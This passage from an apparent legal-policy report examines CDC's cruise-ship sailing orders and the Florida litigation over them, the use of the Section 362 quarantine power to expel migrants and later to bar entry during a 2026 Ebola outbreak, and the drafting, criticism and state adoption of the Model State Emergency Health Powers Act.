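No company could get past the early steps. CDC expected companies to finish testing crews by December 29, but did not publish instructions for the port, hospital and housing agreements until April 2, 2021. It blamed shortages of test equipment, the change of administration in January and the time it took to consult other agencies. The trade group called the new instructions "largely unworkable," and Florida sued on April 8.

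CDC then moved much faster. On April 12, it began meeting with cruise companies twice a week. On April 28, it promised to answer certificate applications within five business days and said ships could skip the simulated voyage if at least 98 percent of crew and 95 percent of passengers were vaccinated. It later lowered the crew figure to 95 percent. It published the remaining instructions on May 5, the day its response to Florida's request for an injunction was due.

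The lawsuit may have hurried CDC, but vaccination was also spreading quickly that spring, which made a restart safer. Royal Caribbean ran the first simulated voyage from June 20 to 22. Four days later it ran the first passenger voyage on a different ship, which had met the vaccination threshold.

### *Florida v. Becerra*

Florida argued that CDC had exceeded its powers and was costing the state money in unemployment benefits and lost port revenue. After mediation failed, Judge Steven Merryday barred CDC from enforcing the Conditional Sailing Order on ships using Florida ports. He ruled in *Florida v. Becerra* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2021) on June 18 but delayed the ruling's effect until July 18.

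CDC read Section 361 as allowing any measure it found necessary. Merryday held that the words "other measures" at the end of the statute's list cover only measures similar to the listed examples, such as inspection and disinfection, because otherwise Congress would have had no reason to write the list. He also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives an agency power over decisions of great economic importance.

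Merryday thought the regulations did not support CDC either, because they cover an "arriving" ship and these ships had been moored in U.S. ports for more than 15 months. He also found that past federal quarantines had been brief and narrow, and that CDC had never before held a whole fleet. The Volokh Conspiracy's *CDC No-Sail Order Likely Exceeds the CDC's Statutory Powers* (2021) reprints his passage on past quarantines.

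CDC's lawyer probably hurt the agency's case at a hearing in May by claiming a broad power that Merryday already doubted Congress had granted. When Merryday asked where the agency's power ended, the lawyer answered that CDC had to find that there was a risk of interstate or international transmission and that its measures were necessary to control it. On further questioning, the lawyer maintained that CDC could shut down the airline industry indefinitely on that basis.

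In its *Time-Sensitive Motion for Stay Pending Appeal and Administrative Stay* (2021), the U.S. Department of Justice asked the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, to suspend Merryday's ruling. CDC's evidence corrected several of his facts. He had written that companies must build laboratories on their ships, but they needed only a testing machine about the size of a desktop printer. He had also described the ships as detained, although they were free to leave U.S. waters. These corrections make CDC's order look less burdensome, but they do not rebut his reading of the statute.

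In May 2021, Congress allowed certain foreign-registered ships to sail between Washington and Alaska if they held a CDC certificate. CDC also argued that Congress had approved its order by passing this law. Merryday thought Congress had mentioned the certificate only to identify the ships. Misrahi fairly objects that the law already listed them by name, but Congress could have wanted certified ships in Alaska without deciding that CDC could require certificates everywhere.

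On July 17, a divided panel of the Eleventh Circuit suspended Merryday's ruling. Six days later, the court lifted the suspension without a new request from either side, saying only that CDC had not shown it was entitled to one. It published no opinion for either decision.

CDC dropped its appeal in January 2022 and Florida dismissed its lawsuit in February, with no reported settlement. Merryday's ruling therefore remained preliminary, although the Supreme Court had by then read Section 361 in a similarly narrow way when it blocked CDC's ban on evictions. No court in the case ruled on the original No Sail Order, which had expired before Florida sued. A 30-day stop during an outbreak looks more like a traditional quarantine than a year of conditions on sailing does, but it would still be difficult to defend for a whole industry under Merryday's reading of the list in Section 361.

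### From rules to recommendations

The ruling had limited practical effect, because by July 26 every cruise company operating from Florida had told CDC that it would keep following the order voluntarily. Companies had already paid for the equipment and agreements, and the more contagious Delta variant was spreading. CDC also put some pressure on them by planning to mark ships that opted out as "gray" on its website, meaning it could not confirm their safety measures. Florida called this coercive and asked Merryday to hold CDC in contempt, but he postponed a decision because no violation had yet occurred.

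Norwegian went further and told the appeals court that it supported CDC's order. The company wanted every passenger vaccinated, and it considered Florida's new ban on requiring proof of vaccination the main obstacle to sailing. It won a temporary order against the ban from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida in *Norwegian Cruise Line Holdings Ltd et al v. Rivkees, M.D* (2021), but the Eleventh Circuit upheld the ban in 2022. By the time CDC was ready to let ships sail, Florida was suing to reopen the industry while also forbidding one of the main safety measures that companies wanted to use.

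Outside Florida, the Conditional Sailing Order stayed in force until January 15, 2022, when CDC made the whole program voluntary. Eighteen cruise lines with 110 ships had joined by February 18. CDC ended the program on July 18, 2022, and left each line to choose its own precautions.

### Did CDC keep the industry shut too long?

The case for originally stopping the cruises is strong. Before the *Diamond Princess* went into quarantine, each infected person aboard passed the virus to about 15 others, according to a study that CDC cited. Many passengers were old, no vaccine existed, and every large outbreak took hospital beds and staff from people on land. For most of 2020, even the cruise industry did not want to sail.

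The conditions for restarting were also mostly sensible. About three-quarters of the people who answered CDC's request for comments wanted cruises to resume, but most of those supporters also wanted more health precautions. The companies kept following the rules in Florida, which suggests that they found them tolerable, although the threat of a gray label weakens this evidence.

CDC's conduct in the first months of 2021 is much harder to defend. It had made a simulated voyage a condition of sailing, then took more than five months to publish the instructions companies needed to arrange one. During that time, preparing well brought a company no closer to sailing, which defeated the purpose of replacing the ban. By June 4, only two of an estimated 59 eligible ships had certificates. By October 21, CDC had approved 53 applications, so companies could meet the conditions once they knew what was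 required.

Merryday also pointed out that CDC gave airlines, hotels and casinos recommendations but gave cruise ships binding orders. CDC could reasonably answer that the virus spread faster on ships and that a passenger who fell ill at sea could not easily reach a hospital. Those differences justified stricter rules for ships, but not leaving cruise companies without instructions.

The cost of the delay is hard to measure. CDC accepted that the Conditional Sailing Order, if it counted as a rule, would be a "major rule", a category that includes rules likely to affect the economy by more than $100 million. The multibillion-dollar industry's losses over 15 months were certainly far larger, but CDC's orders did not cause all of them. Cruise lines had chosen not to sail through October 2020, and Canada, Australia and several European and Caribbean countries had also imposed restrictions. The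 fairest figure to attribute to CDC would be the income that companies lost because the instructions came late, which depends on how many people would have booked a cruise in the winter of 2021.

Misrahi suggests that Congress give CDC a clearer emergency power, modeled on the Transportation Security Administration's. That agency can issue urgent rules without public comment, but they lapse after 90 days unless a board drawn mainly from Cabinet departments approves them. A similar deadline would have made CDC explain the missing instructions to other officials by the end of January 2021. The board's members would still work for the President, so the board would be better at curbing delay than at stopping an administration determined to keep an industry closed.

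## The use of a quarantine power to expel migrants

Section 362 of the Public Health Service Act lets the government bar people who might bring in a disease from entering the country. From March 2020 to May 2023, border officers used it to expel migrants more than 2.8 million times, usually without letting them ask for asylum. The policy became known as "Title 42," after the part of the U.S. Code that contains federal health law.

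### A cholera law from 1893

Congress passed the original version of the quarantine law in February 1893, a few months after ships from Europe had brought cholera to New York harbor. President Hoover used it in 1929 to restrict passenger travel from China and the Philippines during an outbreak of meningitis. Congress moved the power into the Public Health Service Act in 1944.

Section 362, as quoted in CDC's *Control of Communicable Diseases; Foreign Quarantine* (2026), lets the Secretary prohibit the introduction of people or goods from a foreign country, "in whole or in part," after making two findings. The first is that there is a "serious danger" that a communicable disease in that country will be introduced into the United States. The second is that people or goods from the country increase this danger so much that public health requires suspending "the right to introduce" them. The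 prohibition can last as long as the Secretary thinks necessary, with no maximum term, and it does not require a Section 319 declaration.

Section 362 requires regulations "approved by the President," but an executive order reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Suspension of entries and imports from designated places* assigns the President's functions under that section to the HHS Secretary. The health department can therefore approve its own regulations.

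### How a ban on entry became a power to expel

On March 20, 2020, CDC issued a new regulation and, under it, an order signed by its director, Robert Redfield. The statute, Section 362, does not mention asylum or the removal of people who have already crossed the border, so the regulation had to address both. Immigration law generally allows anyone physically present in the United States to apply for asylum, no matter how they arrived.

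CDC filled these gaps with definitions, which it made permanent that September. It defined "introduction" to cover movement into the country that brings a person into contact with people or property there, so the term could still apply to a migrant whom officers caught just inside the border. It defined suspending the right to introduce someone as "the temporary cessation of the effect of any law" that might otherwise let that person in, which CDC read to include asylum law.

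CDC (2026) explains in a later order that the September version also defined "serious danger" as the probable introduction of even one person who could transmit the disease, whether or not Americans were already infected. An agency could have met that test for COVID-19 at almost any time after January 2020.

The order applied to people who arrived from Mexico or Canada without valid travel documents and would otherwise have waited in crowded border stations. Suppose a Honduran family crossed the Rio Grande in April 2020. Before the order, the parents could have told an officer that they feared returning home, and an asylum officer would have interviewed them. Under the order, agents could record their details and drive them back to Mexico within hours. Border Patrol instructions allowed screening for people who volunteered a credible fear of torture, but agents did not have to ask whether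 anyone had such a fear.

Redfield's order initially lasted 30 days. CDC extended it in April and in May removed the fixed end date, leaving only periodic reviews.

### The number of expulsions

Customs and Border Protection, the agency that includes the Border Patrol, published monthly counts. In round numbers, they come to:

| Federal fiscal year (October to September) | Expulsions |
|---|---|
| 2020, from March 21 | 200,000 |
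| 2021 | 1.1 million |
| 2022 | 1.1 million |
| 2023, to May 11 | 500,000 |

The Trump administration started the expulsions, but most took place under President Biden. The total had reached about 1.7 million by March 2022, according to The New Republic's *Biden May Finally End a Brutal, Trump-Era Immigration Policy* (2022).

These figures count expulsions, and one person could account for several. An expelled migrant received no formal removal order, so trying again carried little legal risk. This gave some migrants a reason to cross repeatedly, although the policy was meant to reduce contact between migrants and officers. In fiscal year 2021, about 27 percent of the people the Border Patrol caught had already been caught in the previous 12 months, compared with 7 percent in 2019.

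The New Republic reported that the advocacy group Human Rights First had linked the expulsion policy to nearly 10,000 kidnappings, rapes and other attacks on migrants.

### Was disease the reason?

The government based its case on conditions in border stations, which were designed to hold people for short periods and had little room to separate them and no proper place to quarantine the sick. CDC argued that an infected migrant could start an outbreak among detainees and officers, and that patients would then fill small hospitals near the border. This was a serious argument in March 2020, when there was no vaccine and tests were scarce.

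However, CDC's disease specialists did not propose the order. The Associated Press reported in October 2020 that Vice President Pence had told Redfield to issue it after agency experts refused to support it. Martin Cetron, who ran CDC's quarantine division, later told congressional investigators that the proposal came from outside his team, and he declined to sign the order. Anne Schuchat, then the agency's second-ranking official, told them that the evidence at the time did not support the order.

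Some officials had wanted such an order before the pandemic. The New York Times reported in May 2020 that the White House adviser Stephen Miller had looked for ways to use health powers at the border during outbreaks of mumps and flu in 2019.

The exemptions also raised doubts. The order still let U.S. citizens, permanent residents and travelers with valid visas cross, although separate rules restricted tourism. The government could answer that these travelers usually passed through a checkpoint in minutes, while an asylum seeker might spend days in a cell. That explains much of the difference in treatment, but it also means the order responded to conditions in government buildings, which officials could have changed by testing people, processing them outdoors or releasing them sooner to relatives.

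Later exceptions weakened the argument that expulsions were needed to limit the spread of COVID-19 in border stations. In early 2021 the Biden administration stopped expelling unaccompanied children, who also had to pass through those stations. In March 2022 it authorized officers to admit Ukrainians case by case. Both groups had strong humanitarian claims, but so did many people whom officers continued to expel, as Monette Zard, a specialist in migration and health at Columbia University, told The New Republic.

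### Three years of litigation

Migrant families sued in *Huisha-Huisha v. Mayorkas*. In September 2021, Judge Emmet Sullivan in Washington found that Section 362 probably did not authorize expulsions. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court there, partly disagreed in March 2022. It held that the government could probably expel the families and deny them asylum, because asylum is discretionary, but could not send them to places where they would face persecution or torture. Judge Walker, who wrote the opinion, also thought it "far from clear" that the order still served any health purpose.

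On April 1, 2022, CDC Director Rochelle Walensky announced that the order would end on May 23, since vaccines, tests and treatments had made it unnecessary. Arizona, Louisiana and Missouri sued two days later, and other states joined them. On May 20, Judge Robert Summerhays in Louisiana blocked the termination because CDC had not first asked for public comments.

CDC had also started the expulsions without asking for comments, citing the emergency. Summerhays had a reasonable legal point, since CDC had been reviewing the order regularly and could have planned ahead. But under the Louisiana ruling, the agency could impose the order in a day and needed months to lift it, which is perverse for an emergency power.

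In November 2022, Sullivan set aside the whole policy as arbitrary, finding that CDC had not properly considered the harm to migrants or less restrictive measures. He gave the government until December 21 to end it. Nineteen states asked to join the case to defend the policy, but the D.C. Circuit refused because they had waited too long.

On December 27, the Supreme Court voted five to four to let the expulsions continue. It agreed to consider only whether the states could join the case, and did not rule on the policy's legality. In a dissent joined by Justice Jackson, Justice Gorsuch noted that the states did not seriously dispute that the health justification had lapsed, and wrote that "the current border crisis is not a COVID crisis." In his view, courts should not prolong a measure designed for one emergency because elected officials had failed to deal with another.

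The courts never settled whether the expulsions were lawful. Since August 2021, CDC's order had been set to expire with the Section 319 emergency, which HHS routinely renewed. Both ended on May 11, 2023, and the Supreme Court disposed of the states' case a week later. The Department of Homeland Security replaced the expulsions with an immigration rule that made most people who crossed without permission ineligible for asylum.

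### Why states that opposed pandemic rules defended this one

Arizona, Louisiana and Missouri sued to keep the expulsions, and Florida joined their case. The first three states had sued in 2021 to stop federal vaccination requirements, and Florida had sued to lift federal restrictions on cruise ships.

Their court papers explain the apparent contradiction. The states argued that if the expulsions stopped, more migrants would enter and the states would have to spend more on schools, health care and policing. None of these costs depended on whether the migrants had COVID-19. Federal officials also expected more crossings. Homeland Security was preparing for as many as 18,000 encounters a day, according to The New Republic.

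The states could fairly say they were consistent on a different principle, since a vaccination rule restricts residents and a border rule restricts people with no established right to enter. They could also accuse the Biden administration of inconsistency, because in April 2022 it both declared the border order unnecessary and extended the rule requiring masks on planes. But the states' argument for keeping the expulsions was about migration, and by then that was the main argument anyone was making.

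### The power returns for Ebola

News outlets reported in early 2025 that the second Trump administration was considering a new border order based on tuberculosis, but it did not issue one that year. The administration restricted asylum through a proclamation that described migration as an "invasion." The Supreme Court has agreed to review that policy (CBS News, *Supreme Court takes up case over Trump effort to suspend asylum access*), but the case does not concern Section 362.

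CDC used Section 362 on May 18, 2026, for the first time since the pandemic, according to IBTimes UK's *Ebola Travel Ban Invoked for First Time Since COVID*. A rare strain of Ebola with no approved vaccine was spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and had reached Uganda. CDC barred most foreigners who had been in either country, or in neighboring South Sudan, during the previous 21 days, the longest that symptoms usually take to appear after infection. On the same day, CDC assessed the immediate risk to the American public as low. It could still find a serious danger because its definition of that term requires only the probable arrival of one infected traveler.

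Four days later, CDC extended the ban to lawful permanent residents (green-card holders), whom the COVID-19 order had exempted. It had to amend its 2020 regulation to do so. According to Tozzi and Nix's *US to keep out green-card holders returning from Ebola-hit regions*, the agency cited its limited capacity to monitor travelers and argued that exclusion was less of a burden for green-card holders than for citizens because green-card holders were more likely to have ties abroad. That may be true on average, but exclusion would still be a heavy burden for someone whose home, job and children are in the United States.

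CDC has renewed the order about every 30 days. The November 10 order was due to last until December 10, 2026, and the regulation covering green-card holders now runs to May 25, 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *US extends public health rule allowing entry restrictions on green card holders* (2026). CDC also plans a permanent version of the regulation for future outbreaks.

KFF's *New Ebola Quarantine Rule Bars Entry of Noncitizens, Including Green Card Holders* (2026) reports that the government relied on airport screening in earlier Ebola outbreaks and did not bar noncitizens in this way. According to The Straits Times' *US extends travel ban to permanent residents who’ve visited Ebola-hit countries*, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention said such bans were often unnecessary and ineffective. Hidalgo (2026), in *New (2026) Title 42 Order*, wrote that the immigrant legal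 group RAICES was preparing legal challenges and described the order as a barrier to asylum.

### Telling a new use from a repurposing

An emergency law has to allow for uses its drafters did not foresee. Repurposing differs from this because officials use the stated emergency mainly to reach a goal that the statute does not serve. The two can look the same in the written record, since CDC made the required finding in both 2020 and 2026.

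A court's finding that officials acted lawfully does not show why they acted, especially when the statute is worded broadly. The D.C. Circuit thought that most of what the government was doing under Section 362 was probably lawful, but in the same opinion it doubted that the expulsion order did anything for public health.

Novelty is also a poor guide to whether a use of Section 362 is proper. The government first used the section for mass expulsions in 2020, but it did not use it against Ebola until 2026, and a virus that travels by air may require measures that Congress could not have imagined in 1893.

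The origin of a proposal is better evidence. Miller's earlier interest and the specialists' objections are good reasons to suspect the March 2020 order. They do not prove that it was useless, because an official can have a political motive for a measure that also slows a disease, and experts can be too cautious. The order's origin also does not explain why Biden's officials, who had different views on immigration, kept the policy for more than a year.

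A more useful test is to compare the people an order covers with the people who pose the risk. The COVID-19 order did fairly badly, since it applied based on travel documents and the virus was already spreading on both sides of the border. The Ebola order does better because it applies based on where a traveler has recently been, but it still exempts citizens, who can carry the same virus. In a commentary on the May order, Gounder argues that this exemption defeats the purpose if the danger comes from travelers without symptoms. CDC's answer is that fewer arrivals leave more staff to monitor returning citizens. Citizens also have a much stronger legal claim to enter the country, so their exemption is weak evidence about CDC's motives.

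The most revealing test of an emergency health measure is whether it changes when the danger does. If officials are using a power for health, new vaccines or falling infections should weaken their case for it, and a rise in border crossings alone should not strengthen it. The expulsions failed this test by 2022. Vaccines and tests were widely available and CDC wanted to stop the expulsions, but the dispute over ending the order was largely about how many migrants would come. The order may have been a defensible precaution at first, but by then it was working as immigration policy.

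The Ebola order has a mixed record so far. Confirmed cases in Congo rose from 1,873 to 4,318 in the four weeks before the August renewal, which supports keeping Congo on the list of restricted countries. But Uganda had declared its outbreak over on July 28, and South Sudan had reported no cases. CDC's *Continuing the Suspension of the Right to Introduce Certain Persons from Countries* (2026) kept both on the list because infected people might cross from Congo. All three countries were still on it in November.

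That risk is real, but CDC did not specify how long Uganda would have to remain free of Ebola before its travelers could enter again. Congress could require the agency to state such a condition in every order under Section 362, and let it lift the order without public comment once the condition is met. A judge reviewing a renewal could then check whether that condition had been met, which is easier than deciding what officials privately wanted.

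## The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act and the states

Governors and state health officials, not the CDC, issued the orders that closed restaurants and told people to stay at home in spring 2020. The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act was meant to set out in advance what powers states would have in an outbreak, and by 2003 about twenty states had enacted parts of it. But when COVID-19 arrived, most governors relied mainly on general disaster laws.

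### A first draft in seventeen days

Doctors diagnosed the first anthrax victim, Robert Stevens of Florida, on October 4, 2001. Two days later, according to *Modernizing Local Responses to Public Health Emergencies* (Reich 2003), Gene Matthews, the CDC's general counsel, asked Lawrence Gostin to draft a law for the states. Gostin's center posted its first draft on October 23.

The model act built on earlier work and existing law. Gostin (2002), in *The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act*, explains that a slower project to modernize state public health law was already under way, and that officials had run exercises simulating smallpox and plague attacks. His team also took much of the act's wording from existing statutes. The definition of an emergency came from Colorado, several property powers from Georgia, and part of the quarantine procedure from California. Gostin hoped this borrowing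 would keep radical new powers out of the act and make it easier for legislators to accept.

He also feared that governments acting alone would write something harsher while the country was frightened. Still, seventeen days is a short time to draft a law about confining people and seizing property, and the second draft, dated December 21, changed several important points.

| Subject | October draft | December draft |
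|---|---|---|
| Diseases covered | Broad enough to raise fears about HIV/AIDS and ordinary flu | Only bioterrorism, or an agent that is new or was previously controlled or eradicated |
| Vote needed for the legislature to end an emergency | Two-thirds, after 60 days | Simple majority, at any time |
| Criminal penalties | For refusing vaccination, treatment or isolation | For breaking isolation or quarantine rules |
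| Description of the powers | "Controlling" people and property | "Protecting" people and "managing" property |
| Rationing | Named firearms and alcohol | Lists food, fuel, clothing and "other commodities" |

The Heritage Foundation's *The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act*, a critical commentary, is the source for the last two changes. It argued that the softer wording was cosmetic and that "other commodities" could still include guns.

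Gostin slightly overstates what the revision changed when he writes that it removed the criminal penalties for disobeying isolation orders. The December text, the Center for Law and the Public's Health's *The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* (2001), still makes it a misdemeanor to break the rules of isolation or quarantine. The same copy lets the legislature end an emergency "after sixty (60) days at any time," apparently because someone forgot to delete the sixty-day condition from the October version. Another copy, the *Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* (2001), has only "at any time." A state that used the wrong copy could have made its legislature wait two months to end an emergency.

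### Declaring an emergency

Under the December text, a governor can declare an emergency over an illness that has broken out or is imminent. Officials must believe that its cause is bioterrorism, or a germ or toxin that is new or was once under control. The illness must also be highly likely to cause many deaths, many serious or long-term disabilities, or widespread exposure that threatens substantial future harm. The drafters put natural disasters, chemical releases and nuclear accidents in brackets so each state could decide whether to include them.

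COVID-19 clearly met this definition by March 2020. The definition is much more demanding than the trigger in Section 319. But the model act does not specify how many deaths count as a large number, and a governor has to estimate the probability early, when the evidence is poor.

The governor must consult the state's public health authority before declaring an emergency, unless the situation calls for immediate action. The declaration has to describe the emergency and its causes, and name the area it covers and the agency in charge. It expires after 30 days. The governor may renew it for another 30 days under the same standards, and the act sets no limit on the number of renewals.

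The legislature can end the emergency by majority vote in both chambers, but only if it finds that the illness no longer poses the high probability of harm that justified the emergency. Legislators who agree that the disease is still dangerous but think the governor is handling it badly cannot end the emergency on that ground.

### Records, property and supplies

Some of the act's powers apply without an emergency declaration. Doctors have 24 hours to report any illness that could cause an emergency, and must include the patient's name, race, occupation, and home and work addresses. Pharmacists must report unusual trends in prescriptions, and veterinarians and livestock owners must report suspicious animal diseases. Health officials must then trace and interview people who may have been exposed.

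Reich supported the act in general but thought these rules gave officials more personal information than they needed. He proposed that doctors send a case number first and release the patient's identity only if officials wanted to follow up. He also thought compulsory interviews might require a warrant when no emergency was in force.

A declaration gives the health authority much stronger powers. The authority may close any building that it has reasonable cause to think endangers public health. It can also take over hospitals, seize and ration medical supplies, and restrict movement in a threatened area. It may require the state's own doctors and nurses to help as a condition of keeping their licenses, and waive licensing rules for doctors and nurses from other states.

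The state has to pay for property that it takes for its own use, but not for property that it closes or destroys as a danger. For example, if it takes over a hotel to house quarantined travelers and closes the restaurant next door because the virus could spread there, it must compensate the hotel's owner but not the restaurant's. If it seizes a company's drugs, it pays only what they cost to produce. Gostin defends the rule on closures by arguing that officials would hesitate to protect the public if they had to pay for every business they shut. That may be right for a single contaminated building, but it is harder to accept when a state closes thousands of businesses that have done nothing wrong.

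### Treatment and quarantine

The act allows officials to test, vaccinate and treat people during an emergency unless the procedure is reasonably likely to cause serious harm. Gostin insists that officials can isolate or quarantine people who refuse, but cannot force them. The text mostly supports him, but its vaccination clause mentions quarantine for people who refuse "for reasons of health, religion, or conscience" and does not cover people who refuse for other reasons. An explicit ban on forced vaccination would have removed the doubt.

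The Model Act's most detailed rules are for quarantine. Officials must use the least restrictive means that will prevent the disease from spreading, which can include confinement at home. They must provide food, medicine and a way to communicate, and release people as soon as they pose no substantial risk.

Suppose officials quarantine a woman who sat beside an infected passenger on a bus. If waiting would be dangerous, they can confine her by written order without a hearing. They then have ten days to ask a court to approve the quarantine, and the court has another five days to hold a hearing, which it can postpone by up to ten days in extraordinary circumstances. If the judge finds that quarantine is reasonably necessary, it can continue for 30 days at a time. The state must provide her with a lawyer if she does not have one.

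She could therefore spend 15 days in quarantine before the state had to justify it to a judge. The usual quarantine for COVID-19 in 2020 was 14 days, so it could have ended before the hearing. She can seek a hearing sooner by applying for release herself. The court must rule on her application within 48 hours and, if the application is granted, hold a hearing within another 24. But she has to know about this right and use it while confined.

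### Immunity for officials and helpers

The act makes the state immune from claims over deaths, injuries and property damage that result from following its provisions. Governors and other officials are also immune unless they commit gross negligence or willful misconduct. The same protection covers private companies and individuals who work for the state under contract or help at its request. Someone who lends a building as a shelter without charge is not liable for ordinary negligence there.

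This immunity is narrower than the PREP Act's because an injured person can still sue an official or helper for gross negligence. Private helpers also lose it if their own conduct helped cause the emergency, so a laboratory that carelessly released a virus could still be held liable even if it assisted with the response.

### Annas: a national problem, and too much force

George Annas, a health law professor at Boston University, thought Congress should deal with bioterrorism. He argued that its powers over national security, federal spending and interstate commerce were enough to let it lead public health policy (Lagay, 2004, *The Proposed Model State Emergency Health Powers Act*). He also objected to giving unaccountable health officials the power to have people examined, treated and quarantined. He thought Americans had cooperated very well after September 11 without being compelled to.

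Gostin agreed that the federal government would often lead, but argued that state and local officials would probably detect an outbreak first and stay involved throughout, so they needed adequate laws whoever was in charge. He expected most people to cooperate and wanted powers to compel the few who would not.

Gostin's answer on federalism is convincing, because Congress could not easily have replaced the work of every state health department. His answer on compulsion is reasonable when applied to a sick person who insists on going to work. Neither man was mainly discussing orders to keep millions of healthy people at home.

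### The ACLU: a weak set of checks

In its *Q&A On the Model State Emergency Health Powers Act*, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected that a governor could declare an emergency without a judge's approval and that the act lacked modern procedures for people in quarantine. It also thought the definition of an emergency was broad enough to include HIV and AIDS, and noted that officials had used quarantine to discriminate by race or national origin.

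Gostin conceded that the October definition might have had this flaw, but said the December definition "virtually excludes" HIV/AIDS. He answered the objection about checks by saying that the legislature could end an emergency at any time and that courts could stop a governor who broke the law. He thought the quarantine procedures met the strictest standards the Supreme Court had set, including a right to cross-examine witnesses.

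The December text provides for lawyers and requires written findings, but it does not mention cross-examination. The ACLU's objection about timing was also fair, because 15 days could pass before a hearing. Even so, Gostin could argue that the act offered more protection than many of the laws it would replace, some of which dated from the early twentieth century.

### Orient: doctors and property under state command

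The Association of American Physicians and Surgeons, a libertarian doctors' group led by Jane Orient, claimed in its analysis that the act "turns governors into dictators" and lets the state commandeer the property and skills of the health care industry. The group thought leadership would achieve more than force.

Gostin dismissed this as inflammatory. He pointed out that governments had always been able to seize property for public use and destroy it when it was dangerous, and that the act required compensation when the state took property. These are good answers about property, but they do not address compulsory work. A doctor who refused to vaccinate people could lose her license.

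### Wing: no case for a new law

Writing from Washington State, Wing (2003) asked in *Policy Choices and Model Acts* why the states needed the act at all. He had watched officials, doctors and ordinary people respond to the attacks of 2001 and had never wished that the act had been in force. He wanted more money for health departments, better training for emergency workers and better communication between agencies.

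Wing also argued that the act might weaken governors. Governors in most states have some inherent power to act in an emergency, and courts tend to read that power more narrowly once a legislature has specified what the executive may do. A law written with anthrax in mind could then limit a governor's response to a very different disaster. He preferred to let governors act as they thought best and let courts judge the results case by case.

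Gostin's case for reform answers part of this. He described state laws that did not require doctors to report smallpox or anthrax promptly, and others that stopped health departments from sharing information with neighboring states. A governor's inherent power would not make doctors file reports that the law did not require. But Wing was right that the drafters had presented a long statute without explaining why each power was necessary. His claim that the act had no confidentiality rules was less fair. It has some, though they mainly protect people tested, treated or quarantined during an emergency.

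### How many states adopted it?

The published counts differ because most legislatures adopted only parts of the act. In December 2001, a state lawmaker told a reporter for the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Lawmakers Not Keen on Model Public Health Law* (2001) that he had used the act as a checklist because he expected to "get blasted" if he tried to pass all of it. Gostin told the same reporter that he did not object to this approach.

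Gostin wrote that by October 2002, 20 states and the District of Columbia had enacted a version of the model act or were about to, but later in the same article he wrote that they had all passed bills. Reich counted 21 states and the District in March 2003. Reich's list omits Oklahoma and Virginia, which Gostin included, and adds Louisiana, Pennsylvania and Wyoming.

Reich's count is the best of these early ones because he gives a bill number for every state. But it is a better measure of the model act's influence on legislation than of officials' powers, because a state could already have had many of those powers and never appear in the count. Colorado is missing from both lists, although the model act's definition of an emergency came from a Colorado law.

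Georgia and Pennsylvania are both on Reich's list, but their laws differ enough that the label is a poor guide to a state's emergency powers. Georgia's statute closely follows the model's definition of a public health emergency and adds a stronger check. A governor who declares an emergency must immediately call a special session of the legislature to approve or end it. Pennsylvania also passed a bill based on the model, but its governor's broadest emergency powers remained in a general disaster code.

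### The laws governors used in 2020

All fifty governors had declared emergencies by mid-March 2020, some using provisions descended from the model act. Governor Brian Kemp of Georgia declared a public health emergency on March 14, and the legislature met and approved it two days later. Governor Larry Hogan of Maryland declared both an ordinary state of emergency and a "catastrophic health emergency", the latter under a 2002 law.

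More often, governors used disaster laws that legislatures had written for floods, riots and storms. These laws were familiar, and many gave broad powers to control movement and suspend other laws. The model act is less well suited to a statewide closure. Its quarantine rules cover people who may have been exposed and require court hearings, which no state could have held for its whole population. A governor could instead have used the act's powers to close dangerous buildings and restrict movement in a threatened area, but would have had to argue that every closed shop was dangerous or that the whole state was the threatened area.

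The general laws also had problems. In Pennsylvania, Governor Tom Wolf closed businesses under the state's disaster code, and their owners argued that the code did not cover a virus. The state's Supreme Court ruled for Wolf in April 2020, holding that the pandemic was a "natural disaster." The model act's definition would have made that dispute unnecessary.

Michigan was on neither list of adopters. Governor Gretchen Whitmer relied on a 1976 disaster law and a 1945 emergency law that had no time limit. The legislature refused to extend the emergency beyond April 30, so she continued it under the 1945 law. In October, Michigan's Supreme Court held that the 1945 law unconstitutionally gave the governor legislative power. The state health department then reissued many of the restrictions under the public health code.

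Wisconsin had adopted a definition very close to the model's, but its emergencies last 60 days unless the legislature extends them. Governor Tony Evers declared one on March 12. It expired in May, and the state's Supreme Court struck down the health department's separate stay-at-home order two days later. Evers declared further emergencies over the same pandemic, until the court held in March 2021 that he could not use new declarations to avoid a legislative vote.

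### Which fears came true?

The most dramatic predictions did not come true. No state forcibly vaccinated adults, although some made vaccination a condition of working in health care. States found extra doctors and nurses mainly by waiving licensing rules and asking for volunteers. The fear about firearms was partly correct, although business closures, rather than rationing, limited access to guns. Massachusetts kept gun shops closed until May 2020, when a federal judge ordered the state to let them reopen.

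The predictions about long emergencies were more accurate. California's COVID-19 emergency lasted from March 2020 to February 2023. This is not direct evidence against the model act, because California had considered bills based on it without enacting one by 2003, and the governor used a general emergency law. But under the model act, a governor could have kept an emergency going for just as long by renewing it every 30 days, unless the legislature ended it.

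Gostin had relied on legislatures for that, but Pennsylvania's experience exposed a weakness. In June 2020 both chambers of its legislature voted by simple majority to end the emergency. The state's Supreme Court held that the resolution had to go to the governor for approval or veto, and he vetoed it. The model act's termination clause could fail in the same way under a similar state constitution. Congress's original method of ending national emergencies had failed for much the same reason in 1983.

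The ACLU was right that hearings would be a problem, but it underestimated the problem. The model act provides a lawyer and a court hearing to people in quarantine, but not to the owner of a closed restaurant or a family under a stay-at-home order. Those owners and families had to sue, and the results depended on the state and the right at stake. In November 2020 the U.S. Supreme Court blocked New York's attendance limits on worship services, which were as low as ten people in some areas. A governor who had read Gostin's 2002 article, which emphasized how consistently courts upheld compulsory health measures, would have expected more deference.

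Annas's confidence in voluntary cooperation held up reasonably well at first, as many people began staying home before their governors told them to. Cooperation became less reliable in later months as masks and closures became party issues, but compulsion also became harder to sustain, so the evidence from those months doesn't clearly support either approach.

Wisconsin's experience partly supports Wing's worry about codifying a governor's powers, because the statute's time limit ended the emergency while the disease was still spreading. But Wing's alternative was to let governors act and courts decide, and Michigan came close to doing that. Its residents lived under emergency orders for months before they learned that the main law behind them was invalid. With a clear time limit, people at least know when a new vote will be needed.

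### New limits on governors

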